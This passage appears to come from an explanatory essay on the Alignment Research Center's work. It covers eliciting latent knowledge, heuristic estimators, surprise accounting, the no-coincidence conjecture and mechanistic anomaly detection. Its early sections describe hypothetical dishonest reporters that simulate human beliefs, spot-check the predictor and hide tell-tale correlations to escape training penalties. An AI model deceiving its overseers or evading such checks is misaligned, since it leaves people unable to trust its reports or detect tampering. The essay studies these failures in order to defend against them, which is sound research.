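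So the breaker has to argue that the simulator's task is fairly easy. Some inferences are practically impossible, such as recovering a well-encrypted message, but neither reporter could make them, so they give neither an advantage. If the remaining training questions take a modest and fixed amount of human-style reasoning, then simulation again takes less computation than honest reporting once the predictor is big enough. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats this as a much weaker counterexample than its earlier ones. ARC could not rule out a cleverly chosen set of hard questions on which honesty would be the fastest policy, and it left the idea open.

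Another version of the time penalty relies on the predictor working out the footage last. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has established that the robber takes the diamond, but a human simulator has to wait for the footage. Suppose the robber puts up a false screen that later rips. Until the predictor reaches the rip, the simulator can't tell whether a person would notice the theft. Penalising reporters for using late calculations should therefore favour honest reporters.

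The breaker responds with a scenario in which a robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody could find out. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft may or may not happen. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If that shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favors it.

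A direct translator should work with only one predictor, as a dictionary works for only one language. If someone changes the predictor's internal variables, the direct translator should break down, while a human simulator would carry on as before because it needs only the footage. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a suspect translator of Chinese with a recording in Japanese or Klingon. The builder could therefore train the reporter with a penalty for working with many different predictors. But a dishonest reporter could store a description of the correct predictor, spot-check the current one against it before each question, and output nonsense if they differ. This adds little to the reporter if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model based on a few laws of physics might be, even with a huge number of variables.

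The last penalty compares answers across many scenes. Suppose that when a plan has some harmless-looking property X, the predictor gives a 49% chance of camera tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so the diamond appears safe about half the time. People don't understand X and think each event has a 1% chance, so when they see a safe-looking diamond, they consider the two explanations equally likely. A human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases, a successful defence in another 25%, and almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. Training could penalise this suspicious negative correlation, which doesn't appear when the direct translator reports 49% and 1%.

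A more elaborate dishonest reporter could look for such correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. It would need to know where people's predictions go wrong, but it could find many of those errors with a model only slightly larger than the human one, using a small fraction of the computation needed to consult a vast predictor. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive. The report's later counterexamples are generally weaker than its earlier ones, which is some evidence that the rounds were making progress.

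### What working on paper allowed, and what it cost

None of these rounds needed a trained model, a dataset or a computer. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" points out that researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. A team of two or three can therefore rule out an idea in an afternoon and have no code to maintain afterward. Working on paper also lets them study models more capable than any that exist, which even a large laboratory could not do by experiment.

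According to Astral Codex Ten, Mark Xu wrote in April 2022 that the team had spent about nine months on the problem. The report therefore came out after roughly five months of work, which is quick for a document of this scope. The method may explain the speed, but so may Christiano's earlier work. He had already described the method in a post, *My research methodology*, and had spent years studying debate and amplification, so he began with a good idea of where such proposals fail.

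A small group working this way may also share a blind spot if the same people play builder and breaker. An experiment's result might surprise all of them, but on paper someone has to judge whether a counterexample is plausible and whether the model "really knew" the answer. Christiano and colleagues accept that this ultimately rests on human judgement. Publishing the rounds in full partly helped, because it let outsiders challenge each step.

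The larger drawback of rejecting a strategy after one plausible failure is that the models people actually build may have some structure that makes honest reporters easy to train. A method designed to work for any possible predictor can't use that structure. The report acknowledges that it uses counterexamples that seem plausible but unlikely, and that training on easy questions might work in practice.

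*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* focuses on the worst case mainly because time may be short. A strategy that works for human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, perhaps with little warning, and there may be too few months left to invent another. The report also suggests that a worst-case solution could be easier to find than a practical one, since researchers can work with very simple examples and discard most ideas at once. It predicts that the messiness of realistic models will, if anything, make honest reporting harder.

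The point about time is persuasive if AI progress is fast, because experiments on today's models could then mislead. The claim about ease is more doubtful, since it depends on a worst-case solution existing, and Christiano put the chance of that at perhaps 50%. ARC would still use most of the strategies that fail in the worst case if it had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice. It would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering.

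### Earlier versions of the problem

The idea of translating between a machine's picture of the world and a person's was about a decade old. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment group, had written about ontology identification, and Christiano and colleagues say that readers who find the new problem important should give MIRI significant credit. The earliest account they know of, *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, proposed matching states in one world model to states that behave alike in another. They think a version of their usual counterexample defeats this proposal. If someone tampers with the sensors in state X so that it looks to people like state Y, the best match for X is Y, which is the error they want to avoid.

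John Wentworth's "pointers problem" is nearly the same problem, that of working out which things in the world correspond to the variables in an agent's model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had described essentially the same bad reporter in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*.

When ARC announced the report, it modestly described the contribution as a collection of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard and important. Christiano and colleagues ask only for answers to straightforward questions, while earlier authors often wanted a translation that would hold up in strange borderline cases. They also depart from earlier work by considering a model trained by gradient descent, without assuming that it contains anything people would recognise as a model of the world. They thought of calling the report "narrow ontology identification", but chose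 a new name that would mean more to people who work on machine learning.

### Objections and replies

Some machine-learning researchers told ARC that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback, because nothing shows theorists when they are wrong. ARC largely shares this worry. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" replies that counterexamples provide the feedback that proofs provide in mathematics and experiments provide in science. ARC also counts it as a failure when it tries to make an idea precise and can't. Counterexamples work better for showing that a strategy is flawed than for showing that it is good, since the absence of a counterexample may only mean that nobody has thought of one.

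Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real model reasons with a tidy Bayes net, but they think it would be strange if a strategy that works on a messy model failed on a simple one. They had also tried other simple kinds of model and found similar counterexamples. This supports using Bayes nets as a minimum test, though a strategy could in principle depend on some feature of trained networks that Bayes nets lack.

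Yudkowsky put more weight on faulty labels than *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does. In his view, the best predictor of the labels will always model the person who gives them, mistakes included. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* answers that even perfect labels would not pick out the honest reporter, so it makes sense to first find a penalty that favours honesty. Such a penalty would also leave room for some labelling errors. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, for instance, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. The report suggests scoring an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and having an AI critic point out how a label might be mistaken. These proposals are reasonable but were still untested in 2021.

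Instead of training a reporter, researchers could also inspect the network and read off what it represents. This is the approach of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs. Both approaches would be easy if a single neuron tracked whether the diamond was present. They are difficult when the diamond corresponds to a very complicated function of the whole network. Researchers would then have many possible interpretations and would need a rule for choosing among them, and a good enough rule could also be used to train a reporter. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore treats the two approaches as closely related.

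The most fundamental criticism that Astral Codex Ten reports came from Nate Soares of MIRI. He expects that an AI system may quickly become much more capable across many fields, which he calls a "sharp left turn". Its new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as most human technology came from culture and not from genes, so training might not easily correct them. Its concepts might also change so much that the reporter could no longer translate them. A reporter that kept up would itself be a very capable system, and people would need a way to keep it honest through the same change.

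Christiano and his co-authors had anticipated part of this in an appendix. They discuss models that learn or plan internally, and say they have very little idea how hard the problem becomes in that case. They hoped to solve the simpler case and then apply the solution again to the inner model. They would leave entirely new kinds of AI to future people and aligned AI systems. A true worst-case solution would, by definition, work even with unfamiliar concepts, so that part of Soares's objection is a prediction that no such solution exists. His point about abilities that arise outside gradient descent is harder to answer, and the appendix has only rough ideas about it.

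### How the report found readers

Readers need no advanced mathematics to follow the report. The illustrated vault gives them a concrete case to reason about, and the failed strategies show them what a serious attempt looks like. ARC also invited questions throughout December 2021, however basic or confused, and said it wanted people to understand its research well enough to start doing it themselves.

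A competition that ended in February 2022 drew 197 proposals. The example also reached non-specialists when Astral Codex Ten retold several of the rounds that July. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page by a research group that works on open AI models, credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem. GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a topic page on a site that mirrors the LessWrong forum, defines it in the report's own words. The underlying question was much older, so the new name and the worked example probably helped a good deal in spreading it. But Christiano was already well known, and the competition offered prizes of up to $50,000, so the report might have had far fewer close readers if an unknown group had published it without prizes.

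### What the authors hoped to try next

Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano saw a 25% chance that a major advance would change their whole picture within a year. In his April 2022 summary, Xu wrote that the team had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had found no fundamental obstacle. He thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case.

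The approach that most excited the team starts from the fact that a good reporter's answers should be consistent with each other. For example, if the diamond is in the room after 10 minutes, it will usually still be there after 11. The direct translator's answers are consistent because something inside the predictor links the two facts, perhaps just a large weight between two neurons. The human simulator's answers are consistent because the simulated person is looking for a consistent story. If a training procedure could identify why the answers are consistent, it could favour the reporter whose consistency comes from the predictor.

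This would be hard for a dishonest reporter to get around, because any trick it used to appear consistent would become part of the explanation. But to use the idea, the team needed a definition of a "reason" that a computer could work with, and in 2021 they had only a few rough suggestions.

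## Turning the problem into mathematics with heuristic explanations

ARC tried to define a heuristic explanation, a kind of "reason" that a computer could work with but that is weaker than a mathematical proof. Proof is the obvious candidate, since it shows why a statement is true and a program can check it, but ARC decided that it is too strict for neural networks. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, said ARC hoped this work would also yield a mathematical definition of the anomalies it wanted to detect inside networks.

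### Why proof is too strict

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others have tested how much can be proved about a neural network's accuracy. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on a simple task and wrote several proofs, each guaranteeing a minimum accuracy. One proof checks every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes very many steps. Another shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. The proofs in between use some understanding of the network, and the shorter they are, the lower the accuracy they guarantee.

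The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which Hilton wrote in June 2024, explains why the guarantees get weaker. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that make no practical difference. Suppose an output contains 10,000 small leftover terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they add up to 100. If they are unrelated and each sign is equally likely, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 1. To use the smaller figure, a proof would have to rule out any pattern that lines the terms up, which is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π.

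ARC therefore starts by presuming that there is no pattern, and revises its estimate when someone points one out. Researchers who study the insides of networks often do this informally. For example, when they find a neuron that detects curves and passes its signal to a later neuron, they don't usually check whether another neuron cancels the signal. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the network that Gross and colleagues had studied. It approximates the leftover terms instead of putting a limit on them as the proofs do, and its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy. This is encouraging, but the network is small enough to check directly, and estimates without guarantees matter most for networks that can't be checked that way.

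### Presuming independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the default rule. If we know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the chance that both happen by multiplying the probabilities. Similarly, for two quantities X and Y with averages E[X] and E[Y], we estimate the average of their product, E[XY], as E[X] × E[Y]. Mathematicians have long reasoned like this, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu credit Terence Tao with stating it in essentially the same form in 2012. They wanted to make the rule precise enough for a computer to apply.

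Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, which suggests there are infinitely many twin primes. Most mathematicians believe this, but nobody has proved it.

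The estimate can be wrong by chance. It predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. It can also be wrong because the events are related. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many primes that differ by 1, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, the known relations matter much less. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime, but the effects of divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes make it less likely. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

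Sometimes a correction reverses the conclusion. The simple argument predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers, with about three among numbers up to a million. Finding none in that range would happen by chance about 5% of the time. In fact there are no solutions of any size, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, and there are no small ones. Someone who noticed this would lower the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

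It is harder to say how often the method works. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, partly because they were judging their own arguments. Number theory may also be an easier case than neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network to achieve a result, so the parts of a trained network are probably related in many more ways than the primes, which nobody has adjusted.

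### A program that takes arguments

A proof verifier is a program that checks whether a proposed proof of a statement is valid. ARC wanted a similar program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a formal description of a quantity Y and a list of arguments about Y, and returns a best guess of Y's value. ARC later wrote this guess as G(Y | Π), where Π is the list of arguments. The estimator returns a guess even if the list is empty. It does not look for arguments itself, so its guesses can only be as good as the arguments that people or other programs supply.

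Suppose Y is the probability that a circuit outputs 1 on a random input. One argument shows that the circuit outputs 1 only when ten intermediate values, each 1 half the time and apparently unrelated, are all 1. The estimate of Y should then be 1/1,024. If a second argument shows that two of the ten values are almost always equal, the estimate should rise to about 1/512.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that such a program should have:

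- It estimates any constant correctly.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- Anyone with a proof that Y is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments the program receives.
- An irrelevant argument does not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change it either.
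- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The requirements on this list sound reasonable, but it is hard to satisfy them all. For example, an estimator that takes the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds can give inconsistent estimates. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint for AB is 1/2, although the presumption of independence gives 1/4. The midpoints for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 1/2, so the four estimates add up to 2. But the true total must be 1, because exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the others equal 0.

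In 2022 the team knew of no estimator with all six properties, and its best candidate sometimes gave probabilities below 0 or above 1. Two of the properties were still informal, because nobody had defined what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as connecting two quantities.

The list allows a valid argument to make the estimate worse. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1, a reasonable first estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has doubled the error. Someone who chose which arguments to submit could therefore skew the estimate using only valid arguments. The Alignment Research Center's 2024 overview still lists this kind of cherry-picking as an open problem.

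Running a circuit on random inputs and averaging the results would also technically count as a heuristic estimator. ARC wanted to exclude this method because it gives no explanation. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it probably does so on most inputs, but we still don't know why. Sampling would work just as well on a scrambled copy of the circuit that nobody could understand. ARC looked for estimators based on reasoning from the circuit's definition to its behaviour. It calls these estimators deductive, but it could not formally define how they differ from sampling.

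### Following averages through a network

A small example shows what a deductive estimate of a neural network involves. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. Let z be a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One neuron computes ReLU(z) and another computes ReLU(−z). Each output averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

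Under the presumption of independence, the estimated average of their product is 0.399 × 0.399, or about 0.159. But both neurons take the same input z, so whenever one is positive the other is 0. The product is therefore always 0, and an argument that accounts for the shared input should correct the estimate to 0.

Christiano and colleagues work through a similar mistake in a circuit with three inputs. The last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Treating every gate as independent gives a probability of 30/64, or about 47%, but the true figure is 25% because the two earlier gates share an input.

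The simplest way to estimate a whole network's average output is mean propagation. It works layer by layer, calculating each neuron's average and how widely it varies, and assumes that neurons in the same layer are unrelated. Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of neurons varies together. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is 0 − 0.159 = −0.159 for the two neurons above.

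Each layer first multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. If μ is the list of input averages and Σ is the table of their covariances, the new averages are Wμ and the new covariances are WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. This step is exact. The layer then applies ReLU, which usually makes the exact distribution too complicated to follow. Covariance propagation treats the numbers entering ReLU as normally distributed, with the averages and covariances it has calculated, and works out new ones on that basis. For two standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, the average product of their ReLUs is

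(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / 2π.

For unrelated inputs ρ is 0 and the formula gives 0.159. For z and −z, ρ is −1 and the formula gives 0.

Ignoring a relation between neurons in one layer causes errors in the next. Suppose a third neuron adds the first two, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Its true average is 0.167. Mean propagation gives 0.238, 43% too high, because it overestimates how much the sum varies. Covariance propagation gives 0.153, 8% too low, because it treats the sum as normally distributed. It has the right average and variance for the sum, but the sum can never be negative. Cumulant propagation, which the 2022 paper introduced, can also follow more complicated relations. Greater accuracy takes more computation, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 averages but about 500,000 covariances.

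### Can an estimator predict its own errors?

The six properties from 2022 are not enough to define a good estimator, so ARC looked for more. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have given a higher one.

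They illustrate this by estimating the sum of 20 digits, the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit could equally well be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. A proof that the second digit is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate is the true sum, 78.

Now suppose that the estimator has only the first proof, and the task is to estimate what its estimate will be after the second. The answer should be 90.5, its current estimate, because nothing in the first proof shows whether the second digit is high or low. In general, if Π′ is part of a longer list of arguments Π, then

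G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Christiano and colleagues call this iterated estimation, after a similar law in probability theory. They also propose a related property called error orthogonality. It says that the estimator's error on Y should have no predictable relation to its estimate of any other quantity X based on the same arguments or some of them. If the two were predictably related, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

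Both properties make sense but are hard to use. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation without improving the estimator, by having it recognise questions about its own future estimates and return its current one. Both properties also involve the estimator's estimates of its own output, so they don't directly show how it should handle simple inputs.

The team therefore tried a more concrete version, accuracy, which it could check against actual answers. Accuracy applies to a collection of problems, such as many random matrices. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a simple predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X over the collection is 0. Suppose Y is 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent standard normal numbers, and the estimator returns 3b. The error is 2a, which averages 0. But the error multiplied by a averages 2, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to a, and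 someone who knows a can improve it.

Christiano and colleagues applied the accuracy criterion to two problems. The first was to estimate the average product of related normal variables. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. They conjectured that other accurate estimators are intractable too. Approximate accuracy was achievable under some assumptions about the predictors, but they could not settle the general case.

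The second problem was the permanent of a matrix, which for a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. Using linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of predictors to known answers, the researchers found an estimator that was accurate with respect to three predictors. But it sometimes gave a negative estimate for a matrix with only positive entries. The permanent of such a matrix is provably positive, so the estimator fails the requirement to respect proofs. A more natural estimator based on the same predictors avoided this flaw but was not accurate.

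They concluded that accuracy was unlikely to work as a formal version of the principle. Two test problems can't rule it out, but in the second, the plainly worse estimator scored better on accuracy, which is a good reason to try other formal versions. They left open whether any of those would do better.

Most of the work dates from 2023, about a year before outsiders could read about these barriers. The five authors include all three of ARC's permanent researchers in the summer of 2023. They may have spent only part of their time on it, but one unsuccessful line of work can involve everyone in a team that small.

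### Surprise accounting

Even a correct argument can be a poor explanation. Checking every input proves that a circuit always outputs 1, but it doesn't say why. The 2022 paper suggested that a good explanation should make a result less surprising without being too surprising itself. Hilton developed this idea into surprise accounting, which measures both parts in bits. A result with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one head from a fair coin counts as 1 bit and ten heads in a row as 10. The total for an explanation is

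total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

His example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates that read the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

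With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each combination. Each of the 256 outputs then adds 1 bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

The explanation starts with the final gate, which is OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit because the gate could equally have been AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each combination now contributes log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The 256 combinations contribute 106.25 bits, and adding the 1 bit for the gate gives a total of 107.25.

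The next pattern is in the NOT gates. Each wire into a gate in one half has a matching wire in the other half, and the two wires into the final gate also form a pair, which makes 15 pairs. In the eight pairs that come directly from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Noticing this takes 15 bits, or 16 with the bit for the final gate.

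Matching wires at the inputs therefore always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If one of the next two matching gates is AND and the other is OR, their outputs are also opposite. If both gates are the same kind, the correlation roughly disappears. Nobody has noticed a pattern in these gates yet, so the explanation treats them as random and halves the correlation at each of the three layers, leaving −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125 and lowers the remaining surprise to 91.17 bits. The total is 107.17 bits, so the pattern saves barely as many bits as it adds to the explanation.

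The last pattern is that each AND gate in one half matches an OR gate in the other. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair. Negating "A and B" gives "not A or not B", so one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other. One of the two outputs must therefore be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
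|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

Hilton had built the circuit by choosing one half at random, making the other half its exact opposite, and joining them with an OR gate. This fixed 23 two-way choices: seven gates, 15 NOT patterns and the final gate. The explanation's total surprise is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation unless another pattern arose by accident.

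The method also applies to networks that memorise facts. A list of the memorised facts is a good enough explanation unless some rule accounts for them with less surprise.

ARC hoped to use gradient descent to search for explanations with low total surprise while training a model. But the surprise depends on what the explainer considers possible. The final gate adds 1 bit only because Hilton considered just AND and OR, and with four equally likely kinds of gate it would add 2. ARC had no principled way to choose the possibilities for a real network, and in its 2024 overview it described the method as informal, with many details missing. Hilton also knew what pattern to look for because he had built the circuit.

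### Does everything have an explanation?

Searching for an explanation makes sense only if one exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a no-coincidence principle, under which anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it. If 11% of the decimal digits of π were 3s, for example, most mathematicians would expect someone to find an explanation, though perhaps not a full proof.

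ARC relies on a similar belief about neural networks. A trained network performs far better than one with random weights, and ARC expects something in the network's structure to explain this completely. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this belief into a precise conjecture about circuits.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which no gate loses information, so the output determines the input. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence, which ARC calls P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and in a random-looking circuit each has a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. If n is 10, there are about a million such inputs, and one would expect 1,024 of them to give such an output. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

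Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. If a circuit reverses every bit, an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that there is always some such reason and that a program can check it. More exactly, there is a fast verifier that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, where "fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the length grow only as a power of the circuit's size. It has to meet two conditions:

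- For every circuit with property P, some short piece of advice makes the verifier accept it.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The verifier may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern has about a 37% chance of having the property. Pointing out the untouched bits makes it plausible that the circuit has the property, so the verifier should accept this as a reason, even when the circuit turns out to lack it.

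ARC's first version concerned ordinary circuits that always output 1. It failed because many random circuits do this anyway, and because a verifier could try a few inputs without needing an explanation. The next version, about circuits that never output all zeros, fixed only the second problem. The current version concerns reversible circuits and seems to avoid both problems, because random reversible circuits behave much more like random functions than ordinary random circuits do.

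To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast verifier either misses some circuit with the property or accepts too many random ones. A single puzzling circuit would not be enough, because a verifier could accept it as a special case. Neyman points out that a refutation could show that each verifier must miss some circuit without identifying which one.

Proving or refuting ARC's conjecture would be extremely difficult. Replacing 99% with 100% turns it into NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short, easily checked proof that it has none. Most computer scientists think this claim is false, but nobody has proved that it is. Refuting ARC's weaker conjecture would prove it, as long as at least 99% of random circuits lack the property, which ARC considers very likely. Proving the conjecture may be just as hard, since ARC suspects that the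 standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it. Researchers could more realistically look for a conflict between the conjecture and something else that computer scientists believe.

ARC has said that if the conjecture is false for a serious reason, and not just because of a flaw in its wording, the team might stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. Hilton adds that ARC would have to abandon this version if random circuits often had the property, since having it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. He also says the principle does not cover ordinary coincidences. Ten bits can specify any of about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen without any special reason.

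The direct evidence so far is slight. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the ones with the property had an obvious structure that explained it. But small circuits leave little room for complicated explanations, and the conjecture is about how explanations grow with circuit size. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from outside ARC, instead uses a plausible extra assumption to derive arbitrarily stronger versions of the conjecture.

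Even if a short explanation always exists, it may be impossible to find in practice. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what it outputs for each input. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer describes a plan to get around this by watching a network during training and recording each structure as it forms. He also says that ARC has no non-trivial case in which it fully understands how to identify such structure and use it in an estimate, and he thinks continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

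### The argument over the 2024 overview

The Alignment Research Center's 2024 overview included a diagram with heuristic explanations at the bottom and several ways of making AI safer above them. In a long critical comment, one reader said that no result justified this placement, which rested only on loose associations between ideas. The reader compared the diagram to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to build all of physics on simple grid-based programs called cellular automata. Cellular automata are interesting and may be useful to physicists, but that doesn't make them the foundation of physics.

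The commenter thought ARC's questions about independence were productive. But knowing which parts of a network one can treat as unrelated is different from knowing which interpretation of it is correct, and from noticing when it behaves unusually. Surprise accounting could help researchers compare good explanations once they had them, but ARC had not shown that it would help find them.

The commenter also wanted ARC to pay more attention to real networks. An image classifier has to deal with the random texture of a cat's fur, for example, and ARC had not suggested which parts of that texture an explanation should treat as independent. Trained networks probably have special features, such as approximate symmetries or separate behaviour at different scales, and studying these might lead to a good theory. The commenter argued that physicists had made progress by finding assumptions that still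 hold when a system changes slightly, while ARC was trying to work with almost no assumptions.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and said his reply did not fully answer its central concern. He set out four versions of the approach, from the broadest to the most specific. He was comfortable defending the broadest and found the second promising. He considered the third a reasonable best guess that ARC should not be too attached to, and the fourth probably too specific. He said that ARC had, in hindsight, focused too much on the fourth.

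He added that ARC's work had been moving towards the broader versions, except for the iterated-expectations paper, which mostly covered older work. He still preferred a mathematical approach to one based on explanations that people can follow, partly because such explanations had so far done little to beat simpler methods on practical tasks. The commenter replied that this was the wrong test, since by that standard Darwin's theory would not have counted as progress until somebody used it to breed better crops.

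The critic seems right that ARC had not shown independence to be the right foundation. ARC's examples made the idea plausible, but its main attempt to extend the list of formal properties had met serious barriers, and it had no general method for finding explanations. Hilton's concession matters more because the team is small. In a large organisation, other groups might have tested broader versions while one group worked on the narrowest. Hilton also told the critic that such detailed outside feedback was very rare, so ARC had few chances to hear this objection earlier.

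*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* is another sceptical account, by someone who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial. The writer left thinking that logic and statistics were separate subjects and that ARC's examples from number theory only happened to involve both. A later conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson partly changed the writer's mind. If every surprising property of a circuit has a reason, some of the reasons will be proofs and others statistical. A circuit might always output 0 because one part checks cases of a true theorem, or almost always output 0 because a random-looking part hardly ever outputs anything else. A complete account of such circuits would need to handle both kinds of reason together. The writer still expects the most ambitious versions of the principle to fail, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the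 reasons for others.

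## Checking whether explanations would make AI systems safer

In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a three-step plan for using heuristic explanations. It would define what counts as an explanation, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a particular result came about for the reason an explanation gives. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, published that December, ARC expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking results against them. It regarded finding explanations as the main technical risk.

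ARC hoped to use the explanations in two ways. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag inputs where a model got a good result for a different reason than it did in training. Low probability estimation would estimate how often a model does something too rare to show up in random samples.

### Flagging good results that happen for an unusual reason

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano used the vault example from the latent-knowledge report to describe mechanistic anomaly detection. The developer starts with examples in which the cameras show the diamond and nobody has tampered with anything. On these examples, the model predicts a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, cameras at different angles agree, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next.

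The explanation has to show how the model's weights produce this pattern. Pointing out that training rewarded accurate predictions isn't enough, since that would be true however the model worked. If the model simulates physics, for example, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a particular arrangement of atoms, and that this arrangement is stable.

Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. The predicted picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer covers it, because the arrangement of atoms did change. The picture stays the same only because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. Even a perfect atom-for-atom copy would count as an anomaly. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a very large disturbance happened to leave their arrangement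 unchanged.

The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Collect training examples in which the diamond appears safe and tampering is absent or extremely rare.
2. Find an explanation π for why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on these examples.
3. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of this behaviour that tampering could account for.
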